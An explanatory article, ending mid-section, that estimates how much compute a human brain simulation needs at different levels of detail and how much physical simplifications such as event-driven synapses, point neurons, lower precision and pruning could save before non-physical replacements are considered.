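# Non-physical simplifications of brain simulation: how much compute they could save and why they are hard to find

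## What a detailed brain simulation computes and what it costs

A brain simulation is a computer program that calculates how activity in all or part of a brain changes over time. The most detailed kind tracks voltages and chemical signals in individual nerve cells. Simulating a whole human brain this way takes roughly ten billion billion arithmetic operations for every second of brain activity. Researchers can reduce that number in two ways. A physical simplification uses a simpler calculation whose variables still represent something measurable in the brain, such as a cell's voltage. A non-physical simplification reproduces only how a part of the brain turns inputs into outputs. For example, an engineer might train an artificial neural network to give the same outputs as a neuron or a whole brain region, but the numbers inside the network would not correspond to anything in the tissue. How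 much computation either kind can save depends on which parts of the detailed simulation require the most operations.

*Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap for the field (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), defines a simulation as something that mimics a system's outward results, and an emulation as something that also mimics the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of description. That level largely determines how much compute is needed, which researchers usually state in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part.

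### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. Branches called dendrites collect signals from other neurons, and a thin fibre called the axon carries the cell's output away. When the voltage rises far enough, channels in the membrane open, and the voltage shoots up and falls back within a millisecond or two. This pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon to the synapses, the junctions with other cells, where it triggers the release of a chemical that raises or lowers the next cell's voltage.

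A simulation divides time into short steps, commonly a tenth of a millisecond, and at each step computes the next state of every element from the current one. The compute needed per second is the number of elements multiplied by the operations per update and the updates per second.

The leaky integrate-and-fire model reduces a neuron to a single changing number, its membrane voltage u:

τ · du/dt = −(u − E) + R · I(t)

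Here I(t) is the current that arrives at time t, R is the electrical resistance of the membrane, E is the neuron's resting voltage, and τ is a time constant that sets how fast the voltage leaks back to E when no current arrives. If τ is 20 milliseconds and the step is 0.1 milliseconds, the program moves u at each step 1/200 of the way from its present value to E + R·I. A separate rule handles spikes. When u reaches a threshold, the program sends a spike to the neuron's synapses and sets u to a reset value.

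One such step takes a handful of operations, so the compute needed depends mainly on the length of the step. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a survey of the field, gives a figure of 4 to 40 operations per millisecond of simulated time. The integrate-and-fire model is a point neuron, with no spatial extent, and it cannot fire in bursts or vary its threshold. The Izhikevich model adds a second variable and reproduces bursts and several other firing patterns. The compute a neuron model needs also depends on how accurately it is calculated. The Izhikevich model takes about as many operations as integrate-and-fire in a coarse calculation, but hundreds or thousands per millisecond in an accurate one.

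Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, working from experiments on the giant axon of the squid, described in 1952 how the spike itself comes about. Their equation adds up the currents through two kinds of channel, sodium and potassium, and a leak:

C · dV/dt = I − gNa·m³h·(V − ENa) − gK·n⁴·(V − EK) − gL·(V − EL)

V is the voltage, C the membrane's capacity to store charge, each g the maximum conductance of one type of channel, and each E the voltage at which the corresponding current would stop. The gating variables m, h and n range from 0 to 1 and determine what share of the channels is open. Each has its own differential equation, with rates that depend on V. No threshold rule is necessary, because a rising voltage opens sodium channels, which raise the voltage further until they close and the slower potassium channels bring it down. Using four variables instead of one, and evaluating exponential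 functions, raises the compute required to between a few hundred and well over a thousand operations per millisecond.

A single voltage poorly describes a neuron with long dendrites, because one branch can be excited while another is at rest. Modellers therefore divide the neuron into compartments, segments that each have one voltage, and give each its own channel equations plus a term for the current flowing in from its neighbours. Such a model can reproduce local spikes in a dendritic branch and spikes that travel backwards from the cell body into the dendrites. The compute required grows roughly in proportion to the number of compartments. Detailed models use dozens or even thousands, though Zanichelli and colleagues, following a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith on the computing power of the brain, note that two to five may be enough in many situations.

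Synapses also need equations. In the simplest model, each spike makes the receiving cell's current jump by a fixed amount. A better model, the alpha function, makes the current rise and then decay gradually. Real synapses also change with use over milliseconds to seconds. Misha Tsodyks and Henry Markram model this as a pool of transmitter that each spike partly drains. Their model has three variables: the amount of transmitter available, the fraction of it that the next spike will release, and the resulting current. A rapid train of spikes empties the pool, so later spikes have less effect (depression). If the release fraction rises quickly enough with each spike, later spikes have more effect (facilitation). Updating the three variables takes about eight operations, so ten updates per millisecond take 80 operations per synapse. That is far fewer than a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron needs, but a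 neuron has thousands of synapses.

### The sum for a human brain

Zanichelli and colleagues price two scenarios. The "simplified lower-bound" one has integrate-and-fire neurons and alpha-function synapses. The "illustrative moderately complex" one has five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and Tsodyks-Markram synapses. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, works through the second scenario with costs per element from the data that accompany the survey. The working stands in an appendix that the language model Claude mostly wrote, which is a reason to redo the multiplication. It comes out right:

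- 86 billion neurons at 3.45 million FLOP/s each make 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
- 170 trillion synapses at 80,000 FLOP/s each make 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

The total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and synapses account for 98% of it. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the web summary of the survey, gives a similar figure of about 10¹⁹ for the human scale.

Synapses take up most of the compute because each neuron has roughly 2,000 of them. A neuron's five compartments need 3,450 operations per millisecond, or 690 each, which is in the usual range for Hodgkin-Huxley equations. Its synapses need 80 each, or about 160,000 together. Replacing the neuron's own equations would therefore save only about 2% of the total, even if the replacement needed no compute. Saving more requires either replacing the synapse calculations too or reducing them in some other way, for example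 by calculating a synapse only when a spike reaches it.

The 98% figure depends on the two least certain numbers in the estimate, the number of synapses and the compute each one needs. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that whole-brain synapse counts are hard to obtain, and that far less has been published on the compute needed for synapse models than for neuron models. But even if each synapse needed only a tenth of the assumed compute, synapses would still account for 82% of the total.

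Simulating a human brain with integrate-and-fire neurons, the simplest spiking model, reduces the compute by less than a factor of ten compared with five-compartment neurons, as long as the program updates every synapse at every step. The neurons alone need much less compute. At 4 to 40 operations per millisecond each, 86 billion point neurons need between 3 × 10¹⁴ and 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly a hundred to a thousand times less than five-compartment neurons. But updating 170 trillion synapses ten thousand times a second takes 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at one operation per update, and an alpha function takes more than one.

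Neither scenario includes long-term plasticity, the lasting changes in synapses that underlie learning, so a brain simulated this way could not form new memories. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that adding it would about double both the arithmetic and the memory required. Both scenarios also omit neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that alter how whole populations of neurons respond) and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Zanichelli and colleagues also exclude the compute needed to fit the model to data before it runs, for which they found no reliable general estimate.

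Simulating a small animal's brain in this detail takes little compute, and drastic simplification becomes necessary only with mammals. An adult fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. At the same compute per element, simulating its brain takes about 4.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which one modern graphics processor (GPU), a chip that performs many calculations in parallel, can provide.

### Why estimates run from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰

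Sandberg and Bostrom did the same kind of multiplication in 2008 for a whole ladder of descriptions. A selection:

| Level of detail | Elements to update | Operations per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of populations | 10¹³ connections | 1 | 10² | 10¹⁵ |
| Spiking network | 10¹⁵ connections | 10 | 10³ | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology, in compartments | 10¹⁵ compartments | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²² |
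| Small molecules of metabolism | 10¹⁸ concentrations | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| Locations of protein complexes | 10²¹ quantities | 10³ | 10⁶ | 10³⁰ |
| Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 10³ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ |

The entries for the spiking network multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the total Sandberg and Bostrom give. This error matters little because they present all of these as order-of-magnitude figures and call them debatable.

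The 10³⁰ row is fifteen orders of magnitude above the 10¹⁵ row because the number of elements rises by eight orders of magnitude, the operations per update by three and the updates per second by four. A finer description has more elements to track, and they change faster. A calcium concentration varies over milliseconds, while an atom in a protein moves so quickly that simulations of single molecules rarely get past a few microseconds of simulated time, even on special hardware. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unrealistic to simulate even one neuron at that level of detail for a useful duration.

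The range is this wide mostly because nobody has established which of these details affect what a brain does, so any row could be the level of detail a simulation needs. The participants in the workshop behind the roadmap did not narrow the range much. According to AI Impacts (2015), the levels they found most plausible correspond to 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

The 2025 figure of 1.4 × 10¹⁹ falls between the spiking and electrophysiology rows, although the simulated neurons have channels and compartments and so seem to belong in the electrophysiology row. It is lower than that row because the 2025 scenario divides each neuron into five compartments, while Sandberg and Bostrom allowed about ten thousand per neuron, or 10¹⁵ in total. If an emulation needed hundreds of compartments per neuron, the figure would be closer to the 2008 number.

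All of these figures are for the compute needed to reproduce the brain's mechanism. Carlsmith instead estimates the compute needed to match the brain's abilities. His central estimate is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about 14,000 times less than the five-compartment sum.

### Memory and data movement

The state of every synapse is stored in memory, and the processor must fetch it, change it and write it back. A count of operations leaves out this memory traffic, which can limit a brain simulation more than the arithmetic does.

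*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* makes the comparison with the H100, a data-centre GPU from Nvidia that has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, can read about 3 terabytes from it per second and performs 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second. To run the five-compartment human brain in real time:

- the arithmetic needs about 209,000 of these chips;
- merely holding the state, at 16 bytes per synapse or 2.7 petabytes in all, needs about 34,000;
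- reading that state ten thousand times a second, or 27 exabytes per second, needs about nine million.

The third number is over forty times the first. Each time the program processes a synapse, it reads 16 bytes and does eight operations on them, or half an operation per byte. The chip can do about 22 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so its arithmetic units would be idle about 98% of the time. Keeping frequently used data close to the processor helps, but by the essay's calculation, even a tenfold cut in memory traffic would leave the requirement at 900,000 chips. If the program reads a synapse only when a spike arrives, most of the traffic disappears and memory capacity becomes the limit.

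Memory capacity was already limiting simulations in 2009, when a group at IBM simulated 1.6 billion neurons and 9 trillion synapses. The simulation filled all 144 terabytes of a supercomputer's memory, or the same 16 bytes per synapse.

Sources disagree about whether existing machines could run a human-scale simulation. Zanichelli and colleagues judge it within reach of a system like Colossus, the cluster of 100,000 H100s that xAI had assembled, which has a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. According to the essay, however, that peak depends on the chips' tensor cores, circuits specialised for multiplying dense matrices, which the sparse, irregular updates of a brain simulation cannot use. Without them an H100 manages about 130 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the simulation would need roughly 108,000 chips, more than Colossus had, before any allowance for data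 movement. This objection looks sound for a simulation that steps through synapses one by one. It also favours non-physical replacements, since an artificial neural network consists largely of the dense matrix multiplications that tensor cores are designed to perform.

Waiting for better hardware helps less with memory than with arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the bandwidth of links between chips by 1.4. Engineers call this widening gap the memory wall. Memory capacity has lagged too. El Capitan, one of the fastest current supercomputers, has about 42,000 times the processing power that Japan's Earth Simulator had in 2004, but only 540 times the memory.

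The links between chips matter because a spike in one part of the brain may affect neurons simulated on another chip. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a simulation that keeps pace with real time has 100 microseconds to compute each step and deliver the spikes before the next one can start. At a hundred times real time it would have one microsecond, which is about how long a single message and its reply take to cross the network, and adding chips doesn't shorten that delay.

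### Two large runs

The largest simulation by number of neurons is a human-scale model from 2024 by Lu and colleagues, with 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons on about 14,000 GPUs. It ran about 120 times slower than real time, so simulating one day would take about four months. According to Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, the bottleneck was the speed of the connections between GPUs. The model used the type of spiking neuron that takes the least compute, so its slowdown doesn't measure how much compute detailed neurons would need.

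The second run was smaller but more detailed. In November 2025, scientists at the Allen Institute in Seattle and Tadashi Yamazaki of Japan's University of Electro-Communications presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, run on Fugaku, Japan's flagship supercomputer. The model has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 interconnected regions, according to the Allen Institute. The institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes the model as biophysically detailed, with a resolution finer than a single cell, and says it simulates the cortex at rest. A human brain has about 8,600 times as many neurons and 6,500 times as many synapses.

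Neither simulation could copy a real brain's wiring, because the largest volumes of mouse and human brain that anyone has reconstructed synapse by synapse are each about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of a whole human brain. Both groups had to fill in the remaining connections from assumptions and partial data. This hardly affects how much compute a run needs, since a processor takes as long to update a wrongly placed synapse as a correct one, but it limits what researchers can learn from the network's activity about how much detail a faithful emulation needs.

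## How physical and non-physical simplifications differ

A simplification is physical if an experimenter could check its internal variables. If a modeller cuts the number of compartments in a neuron model from fifty to five, each remaining compartment still has a voltage that an electrode could measure. A trained network is a non-physical simplification because an experimenter has nothing to compare its internal numbers with.

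The two kinds usually also differ in how a modeller finds the size of the error. For a physical simplification, the modeller can often calculate it from the equations, without running a simulation. For example, when a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron returns to rest after a small disturbance, 36.79% of the disturbance should remain after one time constant of 20 milliseconds. A program with steps of 0.1 milliseconds gets 36.70%. The relative error is 0.25%, and halving the step halves it, for every starting voltage below the threshold.

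Modellers can rarely do such a calculation for a trained network. Instead, they run it on test inputs and report how much its outputs differ on average from those of the original. A network with an average error of 0.25% on ten thousand test inputs may still be badly wrong on an input unlike any of them, and modellers would have to try that input to find out.

The guarantee from numerical analysis bounds only the gap between the program and the equation, not the gap between the equation and the living cell. Physics helps with that second gap only where there is what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on the details of what happens at a much smaller scale. Electric currents and logic operations in a computer are separated in this way, so one computer can emulate another without modelling its transistors. Turbulent fluids lack this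 separation, so predicting the large swirls requires simulating the small ones too. Sandberg and Bostrom treat scale separation in the brain as an assumption. They suggest that it might exist at the synapse, where a simple rule could replace the detailed chemistry, or between single molecules and their concentrations. They think it less likely at the level of minicolumns, which are narrow vertical groups of neurons in the cortex.

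### Cases that test the definitions

The integrate-and-fire neuron is physical if we judge it by its variables. Its only variable is the membrane voltage, and an electrophysiologist can measure the membrane's resistance and time constant in a real cell. The threshold is less clearly physical, because the modeller sets it to a fixed value that makes the firing look right, while in a real neuron the voltage that triggers a spike shifts with the cell's recent history. We can bound the error in the decay towards rest from theory, but we can only find out how well the model predicts spikes by comparing it with recordings.

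Izhikevich's neuron is harder to place. Its equations, with voltage in millivolts and time in milliseconds, are:

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bv − u)

The Izhikevich neuron model is part physics and part curve fitting. The variable v is the membrane voltage. The recovery variable u combines the processes that pull the voltage back down after a spike, and an electrode can't measure it separately. When v reaches 30, the program resets it to c and adds d to u. The modeller tunes the parameters a, b, c and d until the neuron fires in the desired pattern, such as regularly or in bursts. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that the neuron's properties can shift when the time step changes. A shorter step should only bring the result closer to the true solution of the equations. But if the modeller tuned the parameters to match a recording at a coarse step, the match depends on that step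 length, which has in effect become a fifth parameter.

Reducing a dendritic tree to a few cylinders combines both sorts of guarantee in one method. Amsalem, Eyal and colleagues (2020), in *An efficient analytical reduction of detailed nonlinear neuron models*, present a program called Neuron_Reduce that works as follows:

1. It switches off every channel except the leak. The dendrites are then passive, which means that their voltage responds in proportion to the current.
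2. It replaces each dendrite that leaves the cell body, along with all its branches, by one cylinder with the same membrane properties and internal resistivity. Two conditions determine the cylinder's length and diameter. Current injected at its far end must affect the cell body as strongly as current injected at the electrically most distant tip of the original dendrite, and current injected at its base must meet the same resistance as before.
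3. It puts every synapse and every channel at the point on the cylinder from which it has the same effect on the cell body as in the original. It then merges synapses of the same type that land in the same compartment, keeping the arrival time of each spike.

If the dendrites are passive and the current oscillates at one chosen frequency, the theory guarantees that the voltage response at the cell body is the same size in both models. Amsalem and colleagues chose a frequency of zero, which means a steady current. This preserves the total charge that reaches the cell body from a synapse, but not the height of the brief voltage peak. The proof doesn't cover real dendrites, which have active channels, so the evidence for those has to come from tests.

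In the main test, a detailed model of a pyramidal cell, the most common type of excitatory neuron in the cortex, was reduced from 642 compartments to 50. With 10,000 synapses, simulating 50 seconds of activity took 2,906 seconds of computing before the reduction and 69 after it, a 42-fold speedup. The speedup exceeds the 13-fold cut in compartments because the method also merges synapses, and it reaches about 250-fold with more synapses. The reduced model fired 11.3 times per second, against 11.8 for the detailed one. The two models scored 0.8 on a measure of how closely their spikes coincide, where 1 is a perfect match. In a wider test on 88 cortical cell models of eight types, the average score for each type ranged from 0.43 to 0.86.

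When the synapses included NMDA receptors, which pass current only if the membrane voltage is already raised, the reduced and full models agreed poorly at low firing rates and much better above about 7 spikes per second. This is a problem because *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the average rate of cortical neurons at 1 to 5 spikes per second. The reduced model also misses spikes confined to one small branch, since each of its compartments has roughly the average voltage of all the branches it replaces. Amsalem and colleagues recommend simulating the full tree when those local spikes are needed. The simplification is still physical, because an average over several branches can be measured, but we know how well it predicts largely from testing.

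When a trained network replaces the neuron, the network's internal variables have no physical meaning. But its inputs are still spikes at particular synapses, and its output is still a spike or a voltage at the cell body. A modeller can therefore connect it to the same wiring as the cell and compare the two spike by spike.

Zanichelli and colleagues use a language model trained on a person's diary as an example of a simulation that isn't an emulation. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style about subjects the diary covers. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up, while an emulation would either recall the memory or report that it has none. This is because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* also distinguishes simulators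 from emulators using the example of language models, which can finish a sentence as a human would.

The simplifications in this series differ by degree. With each case, the smallest part whose inputs and outputs could be checked against a living brain gets larger, from a stretch of membrane to a set of branches, a whole cell, and finally a whole person. Larger parts are also harder to test, because they can receive many more combinations of inputs and their responses may depend on more of their past.

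### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom give a formal version of the difference between simulation and emulation in a footnote. Suppose a system has a state x(t), which changes by some rule f under an input I and produces an output O by a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A model with its own state X and rule F simulates the system if it produces the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs. It also emulates the system if F is the same as the system's rule f up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. This means that each state of the model corresponds to exactly one state of the system, and corresponding states always lead to corresponding states.

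Read literally, this definition excludes any simplification that discards variables. Neuron_Reduce turns 642 voltages into 50, and many different sets of 642 give the same 50, so no one-to-one relabelling is possible. The definition is usable only after someone chooses a level of description. A fifty-compartment model can emulate a neuron at the level of fifty average voltages if those averages are enough to determine the next ones. They aren't enough when a single small branch fires its own spike and that spike influences the cell body. So whether a physical simplification is still an emulation depends on the same scale separation that would justify accepting its error.

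A non-physical simplification can also be part of an emulation, but at a coarser level. If a trained network replaces one neuron and turns incoming spikes into the right outgoing spikes, the causal links between neurons are preserved, and only the inside of that neuron is a simulation. If the network replaces a whole brain region, only the causal links between regions are preserved. In both cases, the network must also keep track of how past inputs would have changed the original, such as a recent burst that left the cell less excitable. Otherwise, its later responses may be wrong even if its current one is right.

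Ordinary computer emulators mix levels in this way. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that an emulator that needs the result of a mathematical function can calculate it more efficiently on the new machine's processor, without reproducing every system call the original machine would have made. The shortcut is safe because mathematics defines the right answer for every input. Nobody has a comparable specification for a neuron, let alone a region of the brain.

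Chaos complicates the formal definition for both kinds of simplification. Even a system of three neurons can be chaotic, so two copies with very slightly different starting states eventually diverge. A quarter-percent error in a voltage would have the same effect. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, by which a model is good enough if its errors are smaller than the noise already in the brain. A modeller can often show from the equations that a physical simplification's numerical errors stay below that level. For a trained network, the modeller again has to run tests, which must also look for small errors that always go in the same direction, because these can add up while random noise partly cancels out.

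Zanichelli and colleagues treat the distinction as a matter of degree. They rate models on seven scales, including accuracy of wiring, variety of cell types and plasticity, that run from pure simulation to full emulation. On the scale for neurons, artificial network units are near the bottom, point neurons are higher and neurons with compartments are at the top. The integrate-and-fire neuron therefore lies between a trained network and a detailed cell, much as it did when judged by its variables.

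### What event-driven calculation saves

Physical simplifications can save a lot of compute before a trained network becomes necessary. The biggest saving comes from event-driven calculation, which updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. This hardly counts as a simplification, because it leaves the synapse model unchanged.

The method works because nothing unpredictable happens to a synapse between spikes. In the Tsodyks-Markram model, the available transmitter x, as a fraction of the full pool, recovers along a known curve after each spike:

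x(t + Δ) = 1 − (1 − x(t)) · exp(−Δ/τ)

Here Δ is the time that has passed and τ is the recovery time constant. When the next spike arrives, the program evaluates this formula once instead of taking thousands of small steps, and the result is more accurate. The other two variables of the synapse follow similar curves. The program must still compute the receiving neuron's input current at every step, but it can add together currents that decay at the same rate and update one total per compartment instead of thousands of separate currents.

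The appendix to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* counts the operations for one such update. As with the baseline sum, the language model Claude wrote most of this material, so the numbers need checking. Three exponentials and the arithmetic around them take about 75 operations, applying the spike takes 6, passing the current on takes 2 and bookkeeping takes about 10, for a total of 93, which the essay rounds to 100. At one spike per second, a synapse then needs 100 operations per second instead of 80,000, or 800 times fewer.

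The total for a human brain falls much less, because simulating the neurons takes as much compute as before. In the last column below, integrate-and-fire neurons at 4 to 40 operations per millisecond replace the five-compartment neurons.

| FLOP/s | Every synapse at every step | Synapses only on spikes | Synapses only on spikes, point neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ |
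| Neurons | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 0.3 to 3.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Total | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ | 1.7 to 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| Neurons' share | 2% | 95% | 2 to 17% |

The event-driven step therefore cuts total compute about 44-fold. Even if synapses took no compute, the saving could not exceed 47-fold, because the neurons' 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would remain. Zanichelli and colleagues report a reduction of several orders of magnitude for every organism they considered, with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons still updated at each time step, but their data on compute per element don't support that. For the fruit fly, which has far fewer synapses per neuron, the saving could be at most about ninefold.

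Event-driven calculation is harder for neurons than for synapses. In a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, the channels' rates depend on the voltage and the voltage depends on the channels, so there is no ready formula for calculating the neuron's state at one spike directly from its state at the previous one, and the program has to calculate the steps in between.

On real hardware the saving would be smaller than 44-fold. Spikes arrive at synapses scattered across memory, and the essay allows a threefold penalty for this, which lowers the saving to about 40-fold. It then allows another factor of two or three on the synapses for sending spikes between chips, and gets a saving of 20- to 35-fold. Redoing that step with the same inputs gives 31- to 35-fold. The essay's widest range is 10- to 50-fold, and a range about that wide seems right because the benchmarks it relies on cover only networks that fit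 on a single GPU. The saving also depends on firing rates. At three spikes per second, the synapses alone would need three times as much compute, and the total saving before any penalty would be 40-fold. Zanichelli and colleagues also caution that in dense, very active networks, the overhead of handling events can cancel much of the benefit.

Some neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate networks of spiking neurons, already work this way. Hala Point, an Intel system at Sandia National Laboratories, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, about 1/1,300 as many synapses as a human brain. Event-driven software is still rare on GPUs.

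### Point neurons, precision and pruning

According to the essay's appendix, savings on neurons alone can't exceed 2% of the total, which is correct for the first column of the table. The appendix repeats this figure after the event-driven step to justify leaving simpler neuron models out of its estimates. But by then neurons account for 95% of the arithmetic, so the 2% limit no longer applies.

At that stage, switching to point neurons reduces the total by a further factor of about 16 (15 if each neuron takes 40 operations per millisecond, 18 if it takes 4). Together the two steps reduce the arithmetic about 700- to 800-fold, and synapses again account for most of what remains. The factor of 16 depends on how often neurons fire. At three spikes per second, synapses need three times as much compute, and point neurons reduce the total only about 6.5-fold. Point neurons also have no dendrites,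 so the saving is useful only if the emulation can do without whatever dendrites compute.

The 42-fold speed-up from Neuron_Reduce can't be applied to these figures, because it comes from reducing a neuron from 642 compartments to 50, and the human-scale estimate already assumes only 5. If a faithful neuron model did need 50 compartments, simulating the neurons of a human brain would require 3.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and event-driven synapses would reduce the total less than sixfold. Nearly all the remaining arithmetic would then be inside neurons. A replacement model that needs little compute would therefore save more if a faithful neuron model turns out to need more detail.

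Neuron models that take less compute would also help an emulation run faster than real time. In the essay, one emulation runs on 20,000 H100s, each simulating about 4.3 million five-compartment neurons. A chip needs 11 microseconds per step to update those neurons. At ten times real time, each step has to finish within 10 microseconds, so updating the neurons alone would take too long. Updating point neurons would take less than a fifth of a microsecond, and communication and memory would limit the speed instead.

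None of this reduces the stored state of the synapses below the baseline's 2.7 petabytes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that just describing a synapse, with its connections, strength, type and position on the dendrite, takes on the order of 100 bits, or roughly 2 petabytes for the whole brain. An event-driven program can wait to update a synapse until a spike arrives, but it has to keep the synapse's state in memory the whole time.

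Memory traffic also remains. The essay allows 64 bytes per spike at each synapse to read the state and write it back, which comes to about 11 petabytes per second at one spike per second. Scattered reads and writes achieve only 10 to 30% of a chip's peak speed, so this traffic needs roughly 12,000 to 36,000 H100s. The essay concludes that bandwidth is no longer the constraint, but its own numbers leave a thin margin, and bandwidth could become the constraint again at three spikes per second.

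Lower precision modestly reduces both arithmetic time and storage. With 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second. A synapse shrinks only from 16 bytes to 10, because the address of the receiving neuron still needs 32 bits. The rounding error is easy to bound, so this is among the safest physical simplifications, but it can stop some synapses from learning. A 16-bit number has about three decimal digits, so adding 0.0001 to a synaptic strength of 1 leaves it at exactly 1, and a synapse that learns through many such changes would never learn. The variables for long-term plasticity therefore probably have to stay at 32 bits. They roughly double the storage needed before precision is reduced, so the total with 16-bit numbers elsewhere would be around 4.4 petabytes.

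The essay underestimates the number of chips needed for the arithmetic because it counts the gain from 16-bit numbers twice, first by halving the number of operations and then by dividing by the chip's doubled speed. The arithmetic would need about 9,000 H100s rather than 5,000. The error doesn't affect the size of the machine, because storage requires about 40,000.

Pruning, which means deleting the weakest synapses, reduces storage. Synaptic strengths are very unequal, and the essay suggests that removing the weakest 50 to 90% could shrink memory by a factor of 2 to 10. Its central estimate of 20,000 chips per emulation already assumes moderate pruning. Pruning is physical in terms of its variables, because every remaining synapse still corresponds to a real one, but no theory guarantees its accuracy. Thousands of weak synapses on one neuron may together matter as much as a few strong ones,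 and learning might later have strengthened some of the deleted synapses. According to the essay, nobody has validated pruning in a biophysical brain simulation. To get far below a petabyte, a modeller would probably have to stop storing synapses individually and instead store numbers that don't correspond to any synapse in the brain.

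## Why a much cheaper equivalent might exist

Simulating a human brain with event-driven synapses and point neurons would take about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, if an emulation can do without whatever dendrites compute. There are three reasons to think a non-physical replacement could need less compute than this, or the same amount while keeping the dendrites' contribution. First, the brain's abilities seem to need far less compute than a detailed simulation of its mechanism. Second, physicists can predict the large-scale behaviour of many complicated systems without following the small scale. Third, brains work well despite constant random disturbance, which suggests that very fine details don't matter to how they work. All three reasons are weaker if the goal is to copy a particular brain rather than to build an equally capable machine.

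### The compute that the brain's abilities need

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can. A philosopher by training, he consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and that there is a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may lean towards low numbers.

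He gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which counts the signals that pass between cells. A process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals that the cell sends out. A model that gets those signals right can therefore leave out or summarise everything else in the cell. The sum goes as follows:

- A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and a spike reaches each of them 0.1 to 1 times per second on average. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals per second.
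- Each arrival takes 1 to 100 operations. One operation is enough to add the synapse's strength to the voltage of the receiving neuron. A hundred leaves room for a current that rises and decays gradually, and for some unknown complications.
- Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
- Working out when each neuron fires takes another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which comes to the same range for 10¹¹ neurons. The top of the range pays for a single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neuron.

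Carlsmith's best guess is that learning fits within the same budget, and that slower or less targeted signals, such as neuromodulators, add little. He assumes lower firing rates than the 1 to 5 spikes per second that other estimates use for cortical neurons. He relies on Peter Lennie's calculation that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

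The functional method ignores the mechanism. It takes a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, at least roughly, and scales up the machine's compute to the whole brain. One version uses EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. It needs about 10⁹ operations per image, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at the ten images per second that a person can recognise. Carlsmith multiplies this by 100, because the network is not yet as good as a person. He then supposes that recognising images occupies 1% of the visual cortex, which is 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain's neurons. Scaling 10¹² FLOP/s up by that share gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ for the whole brain. He describes the factor of 100 and the 1% as very made-up, and other choices move the answer a long way. His shorter account for Open Philanthropy, the foundation where he did the work, gives these ranges:

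| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Signals between cells | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Retina, if it only detects edges and motion | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Retina, from neural networks that predict its output | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Image recognition in the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The two retina rows differ so much partly because the retina also adapts to changes in light and anticipates movement, as well as detecting edges and motion. The networks in the third row capture more of these functions, but may use much more compute than necessary. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists another functional estimate, by Eric Drexler, who compared narrow AI systems with the neural tasks they resemble and put the brain's basic capacity below 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

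### How much of the gap is left for non-physical methods

The five-compartment simulation, at 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, needs 14,000 times as much compute as Carlsmith's central estimate. Adding long-term plasticity raises the requirement to about 3 × 10¹⁹. Event-driven calculation cuts that 25-fold, to about 1,200 times the estimate. Counting the use of 16-bit numbers as a further halving gives 6 × 10¹⁷, or 600 times the estimate, although lower precision doesn't reduce the number of operations.

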